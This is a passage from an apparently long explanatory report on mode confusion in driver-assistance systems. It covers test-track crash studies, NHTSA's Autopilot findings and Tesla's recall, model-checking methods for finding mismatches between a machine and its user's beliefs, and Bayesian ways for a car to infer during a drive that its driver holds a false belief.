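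The crash rates of the five groups did not differ significantly, though the groups were too small to rule out a real effect. Seven of 30 trained drivers crashed without hand reminders and nine of 30 with them. Those figures are compatible with reminders doing anything from lowering the crash rate by about 16 percentage points to raising it by about 29. The experiment shows that holding the wheel doesn't reliably prevent this kind of crash, though it may sometimes help.

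The 16 drivers who had read the manual also got a sign that the car could fail when it drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did nothing, and the car returned to its lane after 8 to 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may have recovered by then, or that people don't apply what they learn from one kind of failure to another. The drift could even have increased trust among the six who did nothing, since they had seen the car correct itself.

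### Why looking was not enough

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) covers the same 76 drivers. Almost all of those who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer but held back: "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." Others explained that the car had kept its lane and distance well for the whole drive.

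After half an hour of good lane keeping, a driver knows almost nothing about how the car responds to rubbish bags, because it hasn't met one. Even longer experience may not reveal a car's limits when failures are rare. Suppose a car misses one dangerous obstacle in every 1,000 hours of driving. After 300 hours, roughly a year of driving for many people, a driver has a 74% chance of never having seen it miss one. A driver who has seen no misses has the same experience as someone whose car never fails. If the maker improves the car so that it misses one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the chance rises to 97%, so the driver of the safer car is even less likely to find out that it has a limit.

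Drivers who expect the car to act also leave themselves less time to respond. At 70 km/h, a driver who brakes one second after the obstacle appears has about 39 metres left and can stop by decelerating at 4.9 m/s², which is firm but manageable. A driver who waits one more second to see whether the car will brake has 19 metres left and must decelerate at 9.7 m/s², near the limit of an ordinary car on a dry road. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene.

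Pipkorn and colleagues timed the drivers' reactions from video. People showed surprise sooner when the obstacle was the inflatable car than when it was the bag, but they put their hands on the wheel and steered at about the same time in both cases. Victor and colleagues explain this with predictive processing, a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies to driving. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what will happen and responds when events differ from the prediction. A driver who predicts that the car will brake for the bag has no reason to act until the car fails to slow down. Victor and colleagues say this explanation still needs testing.

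The evidence about what the drivers were thinking is weaker than the crash count. Only people who reported high trust in the car crashed, but they rated their trust after the crash, when "I trusted the car" was also the most natural excuse. Attention also mattered somewhat. Six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed looked away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Several drivers said they hadn't noticed the obstacle before the car in front swerved, although video showed them facing it when it first came into view. They may have looked at it without seeing it, which would be a failure of perception rather than expectation. Victor and colleagues consider this possibility but think a wrong prediction explains the results better.

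The setting may also have made drivers less careful. They worked for the company that made the car, they were on a closed track with a safety driver on board, and both obstacles were soft. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene. The experiment had no group that drove manually, so it can't show how many people would have hit the obstacles without automation.

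A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, does make that comparison. Drivers responded to hazards significantly later with the automation on than when they drove themselves, and with less time left before a collision. The researchers found one isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian, which they suspect was due to chance. This fits the pattern from the test track, where people looked in time but acted late.

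These results make it harder to rely on checking drivers' hands. Pipkorn and colleagues note that NTSB reports from 2017, 2018 and 2019 on crashes of cars with driver assistance found that drivers had kept their hands off the wheel for long periods. Those drivers were misusing the cars, but making them hold the wheel might not have changed what they expected the car to do.

### What drivers expected of Autopilot

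NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot shows how such expectations can matter on public roads. The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 111 followed an accidental steering override, 145 involved cars that lost grip on wet or slippery roads, and 211 involved the front of the Tesla hitting a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

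For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and at least ten in 19 of those. Where records showed how the driver responded, 82% of drivers had not braked or had braked only in the last second. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

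If the driver in such a crash isn't looking, neither the driver's model nor the system's includes the lorry, so the two conflict only over what the system can do. The driver looks away because they believe the software will detect anything important. If the driver is looking, as on the Volvo track, the same belief can delay their response. Investigators can't tell from a record of late braking alone whether a driver was looking, so NHTSA's conclusion that the drivers were disengaged may be wrong for some of them. NHTSA also found that these drivers had satisfied the checks Tesla was then using to monitor their engagement.

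NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It attributed the gap to a design mismatch, because the system did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on but had weak checks on the driver. NHTSA also compared Tesla with other Level 2 cars and found that it was an outlier.

The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it said suggests that the driver is not in control, while rival products' names include words such as "assist" or "team" that imply shared work. This is plausible, but NHTSA reports no experiment on the effect of the name. The Volvo study provides slight evidence that wording matters. Drivers in the first experiment, who heard that they would ride in a "self-driving car", looked away for much longer than those whose manual described a "supervised" car. But the second group also got reminders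 to watch the road, and these may explain the difference.

A name or an advertisement can shape people's expectations before they drive the car. A presentation from SAE International (2018) distinguishes these indirect expectations, which also come from news reports and blogs, from direct ones formed through test drives and ownership. Direct experience doesn't necessarily correct a misleading name, because if failures are rare, months of smooth driving will seem to confirm it.

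NHTSA relied on the circumstances of the crashes, especially how long the hazard had been visible, rather than on the number of crashes. Its crash count can't show how dangerous Autopilot is per mile, because Tesla generally receives crash data from its cars only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that police record.

### Tesla's reply and the investigations since

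Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autosteer. In its recall filing, Tesla stated that the driver is responsible for the car and must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, but acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. The risks it listed include drivers not recognising that Autosteer has switched off, or that it is operating where it may not work well.

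Tesla and NHTSA therefore agreed on much of what was going wrong, but they described it differently. The word "misuse" puts most of the fault on the driver, but NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, which means the designer should have allowed for it. Woods and Sarter had heard similar arguments in aviation, where designers would say that a system had "performed as designed" and that the crew had behaved erratically. They rejected blaming either the person or the machine, and argued that the failure lay in the coordination between them. The accidental steering overrides fit that description well, because Autosteer switched off as Tesla had designed it to and the driver had only moved the wheel.

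Tesla's remedy was a software update intended to strengthen the warnings and reduce mode confusion. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update worked. It had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, and owners had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off again. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 98.8% of the recalled cars as updated by January 2026, but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers now have a better idea of what Autopilot can do.

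The question now concerns the more capable system that Tesla sells as "Full Self-Driving", which still requires supervision. *Tesla's remote control function*, an April 2026 report by the German technology news site heise, describes how NHTSA upgraded its investigation of that software to the stage that typically precedes a recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million cars. One of the agency's concerns is whether the system warns drivers adequately in real conditions. Drivers have fewer chances to see a system fail when it can handle more situations, and the name "Full Self-Driving" implies more than "Autopilot" did.

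### Braking for no visible reason

A car can also surprise drivers by doing too much. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers describe sudden braking on clear roads, often called phantom braking. One driver's car slowed from 80 mph to about 40 almost instantly on an interstate in perfect weather, and the driver stopped using the system for about a month. Some drivers blamed Tesla's switch from radar to cameras, and several worried that another car would hit them from behind.

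NHTSA investigated complaints that cars at higher speeds slowed suddenly with nothing ahead of them in the lane. It closed the case, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but noted that this was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

When a car brakes for no obvious reason, the driver may not be able to tell a false alarm from a correct response to something they haven't seen. Pressing the accelerator to cancel the braking is right if the road is empty, but a child may be about to step out from behind a parked van. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation*, warns that surprised drivers may fight a system that is acting correctly. He cites research on antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking in a skid. Some drivers new to antilock brakes were so surprised by how they behaved that they inadvertently kept the brakes from working, which caused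 or worsened crashes.

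## Finding conflicts before a system is released

A designer can find some of these surprises on paper. For example, writing Tesla's rule for steering overrides next to what an ordinary driver would expect shows where the two differ before anyone drives the car.

The method grew out of work on airliner autopilots. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann modelled a machine and its user separately, then combined the models and searched for combinations that indicate mode confusion, as Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, describe. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, automated the search with a program that engineers already used to find faults in hardware designs. In outline, the designer does four things:

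1. Write the machine as a set of states, with a rule for how each event changes the state.
2. Write the user's model in the same way.
3. Hide the events the user can't perceive, so that they change the machine's state but not the user's model.
4. Start both models together, apply the events in every possible order, and look for a pair of states that disagree.

Engineers call the last step model checking when a program does it. The program either reports a sequence of events that leads to a disagreement or shows that none exists.

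### Three states in the car, two in the driver's mind

Suppose a car has three states: cruise control and automatic steering on, cruise control only, and both off. The driver's model has two: "the car drives" and "I drive".

Pressing a button switches both functions on, and the driver believes that the car is driving. Braking switches both off, and the driver believes that they are driving. If the lane markings vanish while both functions are on, only cruise control stays on. The driver still believes that the car is driving, because the only sign of the change is a small symbol that the driver doesn't notice. For now, we assume that the driver presses the button only where the markings are clear.

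Three machine states and two driver states make six pairs.

| Machine | Driver believes "the car drives" | Driver believes "I drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise and steering on | Agree, reachable | Disagree, not reachable |
| Cruise only | **Conflict, reachable** | Disagree, not reachable |
| All off | Disagree, not reachable | Agree, starting point |

The search begins with everything off and the driver driving. Pressing the button leads to the top left pair. From there, braking leads back to the start, but if the markings vanish, the car switches to cruise only while the driver still believes that the car is driving. No event leads from these three pairs to a new one, so the search ends. It has found one conflict where nobody is steering, two events from the start.

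The designer can now change the rules and search again.

| Design | Pair after the markings vanish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable signal, same two-state driver | Cruise only, "I drive" | The driver steers but doesn't expect the car to hold its speed |
| Unmistakable signal, driver who has learned a third state | Cruise only, "I steer, the car holds its speed" | Agree |
| Both functions drop out with a warning | All off, "I drive" | Agree |

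The signal gets the driver to steer, but it creates a milder conflict. A driver who expects the car to slow down for a bend will find that it doesn't. Many people in Kim and colleagues' survey made the same mistake. To remove the conflict, the signal has to show which function has stopped and which hasn't.

Turning off both functions together removes the middle state, so the driver has nothing new to learn. Kim and colleagues propose this for takeover requests, and UN Regulation No. 157 already rules out leaving a Level 3 driver with a lesser form of assistance. But the driver then has to take over speed and steering at once, in a car that starts to slow down with traffic behind it.

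Both repairs assume that the driver notices the signal. If the designer adds a missed signal to the list of events, the first repair leads back to the original conflict. The second leads to a car with everything off and a driver who thinks it is driving. The second outcome seems worse, although the driver may feel the car slowing. The designer can't tell from the diagram which is more dangerous and would have to test both with people.

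The search result also depends on the assumption about the button. If the driver presses it where the markings are too faint, and the car does not respond to the press and gives no clear signal, the search finds another path to the same bad pair.

### The autopilot that forgot its altitude limit

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed "altitude capture", the setting that makes the autopilot level off at the chosen height. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb. Because altitude capture was now disarmed, the autopilot would no longer level off at 5,000 feet.

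As the aircraft passed its assigned height, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the autopilot was in this vulnerable state had been a display window changing from "ALT" to blank.

Rushby gave the pilot's model two plausible beliefs. The first is that one mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and a separate capture setting controls whether the climb has a limit. The second is that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. Rushby then tried a series of repairs.

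| Design | Sequence the program found | What the pilot gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm capture, approach the altitude, choose a climb mode | Believes the limit is on when it is off |
| Capture stays armed until the autopilot holds an altitude | Arm capture, tell the autopilot to hold the current altitude | Believes capture is still armed |
| Holding an altitude no longer disarms capture | Arm capture, approach the altitude, press the capture button again | Believes the press cancelled the levelling off |
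| The button does nothing during levelling off | None | – |

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had proposed the first repair after examining the autopilot's rules by hand. They warned that the repair might interfere with other goals, but they didn't report the conflict in the second row.

The clean result in the last row is slightly optimistic. In Rushby's rules, pressing the disabled button changes neither the machine nor the pilot's model, as if the pilot knew that the press did nothing. A real pilot might believe that it had worked.

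Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief about whether capture is armed, and the program found many conflicts. The pilot's actions no longer led to conflicts once the cockpit had a light showing whether capture was armed and the pilot looked at it before every action. A mismatch could still occur when the aircraft neared its target altitude after a memory lapse. Rushby considered this unimportant because it didn't make any pilot action have a surprising result. But a pilot who did nothing could still be surprised by the aircraft, which is the danger Sarter and Woods had described.

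The example is tiny, with 7 to 14 states depending on the version, and Rushby didn't know whether it matched the real autopilot. But it shows how easily a designer can test a repair. Rushby also suggested using the method to find the simplest user's model that can track the machine, as a measure of how hard the machine is to operate. By that measure, dropping both functions is the better repair for the three-state car, because the driver's model then needs two states instead of three.

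### A formal definition of mode confusion

Researchers had used the term loosely, so Bredereke and Lankenau set out to define it exactly. They treat the user's model as a specification that the machine has to meet. Let E be the behaviour that the user expects to perceive, and P the behaviour that the user does perceive, both limited to what matters for safety. There is no mode confusion if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(E) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(E).

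A trace is a sequence of events, so the first condition means that the machine never does anything the user's model rules out. A failure is a trace plus a set of events that may fail to happen next, so the second condition means that the machine never fails to do something the user's model requires. Mode confusion exists if the machine breaks either condition. For example, after dialling a number, a caller expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone. The phone breaks the first condition if the phone itself starts to ring, and the second if it stays silent.

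The user may not notice the problem until long after it begins. If the automated steering cuts out on a straight road, the car can behave just as the driver expects until the next bend.

Unlike Rushby's test, which required the two models to match, this definition allows the user's model to be vaguer than the machine's. Someone who believes that the steering may switch off at any moment is not confused when it does. That is reasonable, but designers can't aim only to avoid mode confusion, because a driver who thought the car might do anything at any time would never be confused but could hardly use it. Bredereke and Lankenau recognise that keeping track of many possibilities can overload people, and their design rules address this.

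They derive four causes of mode confusion from the definition, one for each place where the comparison can fail. Each cause leads to one or more rules.

| Cause | In the three-state car | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge of the machine | The driver never learned that steering can stop while cruise continues | Document the machine's behaviour explicitly and rigorously |
| Wrong simplification | The driver read about it but remembers only that the car drives | Document the safety-relevant behaviour separately, or mark it clearly |
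| Wrong observation | The driver doesn't notice the symbol change | Check that users can physically perceive every safety-relevant event, and that it reaches their attention |
| Wrong processing | The driver notices the change, then forgets it | Make the machine predictable, and signal any choice the software makes |

A user can misread a display even when it is the right one to look at. Before an Airbus crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people, its display read "3.3". The crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is about 1,000 feet per minute. The autopilot was in another mode, in which the same figure meant 3,300 feet per minute.

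Bredereke and Lankenau tested their approach on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user holds a joystick. They found three problems:

- **Obstacles behind the user.** In a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards. The software may change course to protect it from something the user can't see. The researchers found this while writing down what the user could perceive, before they ran the program. They proposed a light to show when the software is avoiding something.
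- **Slow senses.** The user may give a second joystick command before feeling the effect of the first. At the wheelchair's 6 km/h, this hardly matters.
- **Steering at a standstill.** The user believed that the wheels returned to straight ahead whenever the wheelchair stopped. In fact they can turn while it stands still, which may decide whether it can get past a nearby obstacle.

After fixing these, the researchers checked about 100,000 combined states and proved that no further mode confusion was possible. The proof covers only one user, Lankenau himself, and only while his beliefs stay the same. The third fix was to correct those beliefs. That works for a researcher who has just read the source code, but a manufacturer would have to correct the same belief in every customer.

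### Searching a standard for cars that don't exist yet

A designer can start even earlier, with the written standard that a car has to follow. Byrnes and Sturton did this for the international adaptive cruise control standard in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*. Without modeling any particular user, they had a program list every case in which even a driver with perfect knowledge of the standard would struggle to predict the next mode.

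| Problem | Cases | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The next mode is unpredictable even with full information | 46 | 24 |
| The next mode depends on values the driver can't see | 38 | 12 |
| The same driver input can lead to different modes | 8 | 8 |
| The mode changes without any driver input | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 116 | 62 |

The researchers traced the cases to seven ambiguities. For example, if the car in front slows down just as the driver presses cancel, the standard doesn't specify whether the system should start following that car or go to standby. The researchers suggest always handling system errors first, then the driver's input, then everything else. The standard also doesn't specify which mode the car returns to when the driver releases the accelerator, and they suggest the one it was in before.

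Not all of the 116 cases are defects. For example, adaptive cruise control has to switch by itself between holding a set speed and following a slower car, which counts as a mode change without driver input. The researchers recommend keeping this automatic change and showing it clearly on the display.

To identify the dangerous cases, Byrnes and Sturton simulated a driver who acts as though the car were in a different mode and corrects the mistake after 1.5 seconds. They called a case dangerous if, from at least one starting condition, this driver would crash and an unconfused driver would not. The simulated cars started only 4.5 metres apart, at speeds of up to 144 km/h, so the figure of 62 doesn't show how often such confusion would cause a crash on real roads.

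### Where the user's model comes from

The manual is the easiest source for the user's model, because it describes what a careful reader would believe and many users share it. For *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), a report from the Dutch research institute TNO, Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues identified the states of a BMW 740d from its manual and then tested the car on German roads. The car has modes from Level 0 to Level 3 driving automation.

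The researchers concluded from the manual that the car's hands-off Level 2 mode would start automatically when conditions allowed. On the road, the dashboard only showed that the mode was ready, and the mode started when the driver let go of the wheel. A driver who had read the manual carefully would therefore have had the wrong model. The manual also lists more than 30 conditions for the Level 3 mode, including a dry road, mobile reception and a driver without gloves. Few drivers could remember them all, so most will struggle to predict when the mode will end.

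In another test, the Level 3 mode had just started in slow traffic when the cars ahead sped up and the BMW asked its driver to take over. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but nothing happened because the driver's hands were touching the wheel too lightly for the car to register a grip. UN Regulation No. 157 lets the accelerator end the automation only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that this rule could cause mode confusion. They suggest that the car could respond to the pedal with a spoken or other audible warning to grip the wheel.

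Asking people to predict what happens next can reveal beliefs that aren't in any manual. Kim and colleagues also asked how people would take back control after a takeover request. The most common answer was putting their hands on the wheel (73%), followed by pressing the brake (55%). Only 4% chose the accelerator, so a designer relying on that survey might not have worried about it. Yet the BMW driver pressed the accelerator, which made sense only because the traffic ahead was pulling away. Questions about the next action should therefore describe a specific situation.

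Interviews go into more detail, but people don't always act on what they believe. Some drivers in the Volvo experiment hit the obstacle even though their training had covered the car's limits, so a model built from interviews with them might have shown no conflict.

Watching people use the system helps to close that gap. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) used observation, interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which drivers describe their thoughts as they go. They found mode confusion and other errors whatever the car's interface looked like, and concluded that drivers' preconceptions were a major cause. A designer who models only what the dashboard teaches would miss those preconceptions.

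Simulator and road trials can also record reaction times, eye movements and heart rate, though a slow reaction may reflect tiredness instead of confusion. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that no single measure captures mode confusion. They describe a method that combines a questionnaire about what drivers know with records of where they look and how they drive. A trial covers only a few of the possible sequences of events, while model checking covers all of them but uses a simplified model of the person. It is therefore best to use both, adding users' beliefs found in trials to the model and using model checking to find sequences for the next trial.

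According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), Crow and others proposed building a user's model from questionnaire answers, then repeatedly checking it against the machine and refining it until it is the smallest model that is still safe. That model would be a good basis for training. Heymann and Degani go further in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* by proposing a formal procedure for generating the interface and the manual.

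### Hazard analysis and language models

Hazard analysis works from possible harm back to its causes, so it can suggest wrong beliefs that nobody has reported. In *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, analysts draw a system as a set of control loops and look for ways each could lead to harm. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) includes the driver's perception, understanding and beliefs in those loops. A later version, *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), lists hazards such as a driver who is unfamiliar with the automation and a car that ignores a driver's request. The BMW's response to the accelerator is an example of the second hazard. One resulting requirement is that the car explain unexpected behaviour during and after the event.

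Engineers have begun to use language models for this kind of work. *Context operations to architecture modelling output from large language models* (2026) cites a case study of STPA with ChatGPT, along with studies that used language models to analyse how components fail and to write safety requirements for automated driving.

A designer could also ask a language model to read a manual and draft several versions of the user's model, including likely misreadings. Model checking small examples takes less than a second, so poor drafts would waste little time. But the drafts would show only what drivers might believe, so the designer would still need to find out from drivers whether they hold those beliefs and which others the drafts had missed.

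### What a comparison on paper can miss

If a search finds no conflict, that result applies only to the users who were modelled. *I don't know if I use it* (2025), an analysis of survey answers from 838 people, suggests that age, distance driven and car ownership help to predict who answers "I don't know" to questions about driver assistance. A designer may need one model for a new owner, another for someone who has driven the car for a year, and a third for someone who normally drives another brand. Rushby suggested checking the user's model of one aircraft against a different aircraft to see what pilots need to learn when they switch. The same check would be useful for people who rent cars they don't normally drive.

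Users' beliefs also change as they learn, forget and get used to the system. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that each change requires a new check. Any software update that alters the machine's rules also requires one.

People do not always hold one definite belief about a system's state. *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic* models a driver as having a degree of belief that the car is in each gear. The driver might at first be almost certain that the car is in park, but slightly suspect that it is in neutral, then become less sure after pushing the gear lever an uncertain number of times. This is more realistic than assuming the driver believes in a single state, but the designer has to estimate how vague each belief is.

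Large systems are also hard to check, because each new detail multiplies the number of combinations. Bredereke and Lankenau couldn't check their detailed description of the wheelchair, so they reduced speed to three values and the surroundings to the nearest obstacle in the wheelchair's path. Their check would miss any conflict that depends on a detail they removed. Simulation works better for large systems but tries only some of the possible sequences. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) therefore combines the two methods to look, early in design, for ways automation could surprise pilots.

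Driving software that has learned from examples is harder to check, because a neural network that turns camera images into steering has no short list of states to write down. The program around the network usually has such a list, since the car still needs rules for which functions are on, what switches them off and what the dashboard shows. The conflict behind Tesla's accidental steering overrides lay in those rules, so model checking could have found it.

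The search is much less useful for predicting which objects a network will fail to recognise. The designer can add an event called "the car misses an obstacle", and the search will show that the driver gets no warning. But it can't show which obstacles the car will miss or how often, and a driver would need that information to judge when to step in.

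## Detecting a conflict while the system is running

A search on paper can show that a driver might believe the automated steering is on when it is off, but not whether the current driver believes this. The car has to estimate that during the drive from what the driver does.

### Behaviour that betrays a wrong belief

Suppose the steering assistance has switched off and cruise control is still on. A driver who has noticed will normally hold the wheel. If the driver lets go of the wheel a few seconds later, they may think the car is steering. The car's software can check for this by comparing readings from sensors in the wheel with its record of the car's mode.

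Other signs also come from comparing the driver's behaviour with the current mode, and each has at least one other explanation.

| What the car can observe | Possible false belief | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hands leave the wheel after the steering drops out | The car is steering | The driver is opening a bottle |
| The driver steers against the lane centring | The steering assistance is off | The driver is avoiding a pothole |
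| The driver accelerates while the car brakes | There is nothing ahead | There really is nothing ahead |
| A command has no effect in the current mode | The car is in another mode | The driver touched the control by accident |
| The driver looks away for a long time at Level 2 | The car needs no supervision | The driver knows the rule and ignores it |

Commands with no effect are especially informative, because people seldom give a command they expect to do nothing. The BMW driver who pressed the accelerator to the floor clearly expected the car to speed up. Commands that only partly work can mislead the driver for longer. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* describes a Tesla Model S in which one pull on a lever started adaptive cruise control and two quick pulls also started automatic steering. If the second pull didn't register, the driver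 could stop steering in the belief that the car had taken over, and perhaps not notice the mistake until the car failed to follow a bend.

Some false beliefs produce no sign. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give the example of a car that slows on a hill while its driver thinks adaptive cruise control is slowing it for traffic. The driver's feet stay off the pedals, as they would if the belief were true. The mistake may show only when the car reaches slower traffic and doesn't brake.

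### From a sign to a probability

The hidden Markov framework treats the car's mode as a state that can change from moment to moment and, for each mode, assigns a probability to each belief the driver might hold. This helps designers estimate how often drivers will be confused. While the car is running, its software has a record of the mode, but the driver's belief is hidden, and the software must infer it from the driver's hands, pedal use and gaze.

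**A worked example with invented figures.** The steering has just dropped out, and only a small symbol shows it. Earlier tests suggest that 20% of drivers miss the symbol, so the probability that this driver thinks the steering is on starts at 0.2. The driver's hands then leave the wheel for three seconds. Drivers who think the car is steering do this with probability 0.6, and drivers who know it isn't do so with probability 0.02. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

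(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.12 ÷ 0.136 ≈ 0.88.

The estimate rises this much because letting go is 30 times as likely with the false belief as without it. If the driver had kept hold of the wheel, the probability would have fallen to about 0.09 rather than zero, because 40% of drivers with the false belief keep their hands on the wheel.

If the hands stay off for another three seconds, the software shouldn't simply multiply the odds by 30 again. That would give a probability of more than 0.99, but a driver who is opening a bottle probably needs more than three seconds too, so the second observation adds much less evidence than the first. The driver's belief can also change. If one in ten confused drivers notices the mistake each second, a probability of 0.88 falls to 0.79 after a second with no new evidence.

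Collecting evidence takes time that the driver may need. At 100 km/h, a car pointing half a degree away from the direction of its lane moves about 70 centimetres sideways in three seconds, which is most of the gap between a centred car and the line in a typical motorway lane. If the car is already drifting, the system has to act on less than three seconds of evidence.

### When the car should warn the driver

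The car can compare expected losses here too, as it can when deciding whether to ask for help. Let P be the probability that the driver has the false belief, B the harm that a warning prevents on average when the belief is false, and c the cost of a needless warning. The car should warn when

P × B > (1 − P) × c, or equivalently P > c ÷ (B + c).

If B is 50 times c, the threshold is about 2%. The table applies the worked example to drivers who start with different chances of being confused.

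| Probability of the false belief beforehand | Probability after three seconds with hands off | Needless warnings per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 12 |
| 2% | 38% | 62 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 97 |

The first row might describe the moments after the automated steering quietly drops out, and the last an ordinary drive in which the driver never switched it on. All three rows pass the 2% threshold, but if 97 of every 100 warnings are false alarms, the driver will soon ignore the warnings. B then falls, because the warnings no longer prevent much. If B drops to four times c, the threshold rises to 20%, and the car should not warn in the last row. A brighter steering symbol disturbs the driver less than a loud alarm, so the car can show it at a lower probability.

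A false belief may also be harmless at first. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot watches a man who is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until the mistake stops him from finding the apple, then fetches it from the refrigerator. This avoids needless interruptions, but a car can't wait until the mistake has consequences. On a straight, empty road, the software would have to work out when the false belief will matter, for example at the next bend, and warn the driver before then.

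### The driver who texts

Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, explain why a driver's behaviour is weak evidence of which mode they think is on. A driver using Level 2 assistance who answers a text from their spouse may think the car is in a mode that needs no supervision, or may know exactly which mode is on and decide that the message matters more.

Correct behaviour is also ambiguous, since a driver with the wrong mode in mind may still do the right thing by luck or because the car's display prompted it. Plum and Shi therefore recommend combining several measures and ruling out other explanations.

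Deliberate neglect appears to be common. Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*, tracked the eyes of 30 people during an hour in a driving simulator. At Level 2, participants monitored the system much less, and their monitoring declined further the longer the system worked reliably. Interviews afterwards indicated that more than half had known the car was at Level 2 and needed monitoring. The sample was small, and people may not remember accurately what they believed during a drive. But if knowing drivers look away nearly as often as confused ones, looking away is weak evidence of confusion. For example, if 50% of confused drivers and 30% of knowing drivers look away, seeing a driver look away raises the probability that the driver is confused from 0.2 to only 0.29.

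### Working out a person's model from their actions

*AutoToM* (2025) describes a more general way to infer beliefs, called Bayesian inverse planning. The method assumes that people act sensibly given what they want and believe. The software predicts what someone with each possible belief would do, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each belief is, given what the person did.

Much of the earlier work used this method to infer people's goals, and treated their poor choices as random errors or known biases. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used it to infer what people believe their actions will do. Someone who keeps crashing in a game may be playing well for a game with different physics. In their model, the probability that a person in situation *s* chooses action *a* is

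exp(Q(*s*, *a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(*s*, *a*′)) over all available actions *a*′.

Q measures how good an action looks to the person, given where they expect it to lead. The researchers watch people do tasks with known goals. Their software then searches for the beliefs about the physics that make the observed actions most probable.

The same formula can supply the probabilities in the steering example. Suppose that, for a driver who thinks the car is steering, letting go of the wheel scores 0.4 more than holding it, and that for a driver who knows it isn't, letting go scores 3.9 less. The formula then gives a probability of letting go of 0.60 for the first driver and 0.02 for the second.

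Several different beliefs may explain the same actions equally well. If the software has data from only one task, it can explain any action by assuming that the person expects that action to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, so that one set of beliefs had to explain the actions in all of them. In some tests they also limited the search to outcomes possible under the real physics.

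The researchers tested the method on simulated users with chosen false beliefs. One user, moving around a grid of 49 squares, mixed up the direction buttons. The software inferred this user's beliefs more accurately when it saw more tasks, and when the user mixed up the buttons in the same way on every square. Another user steered a moving point as though it had no inertia, so the point swung back and forth around its target. The software correctly inferred that this user ignored inertia.

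Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their actions best fitted a game that ran more slowly than the real one, as if they underestimated gravity. For each key press, the software used this estimate to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that position. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and fewer crashes. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

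The better landings show that the estimate was useful, but they don't show that the players believed the game was slow. Players who understood the physics but couldn't react fast enough might have made the same mistakes. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because planning takes effort.

The method is harder to use for mode confusion in a car. It assumes that beliefs stay fixed, and the researchers collected 45 attempts from each player. A driver's belief about the mode can become wrong within a second, and the car may detect only one or two actions that reveal the mistake before it matters. The software could partly compensate by considering only a few possible beliefs, such as which functions the driver thinks are on. Sun and colleagues updated their estimates of a driver's limits every half-second or faster, but they didn't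 estimate which mode the driver believed the car was in.

### What a driver's eyes can add

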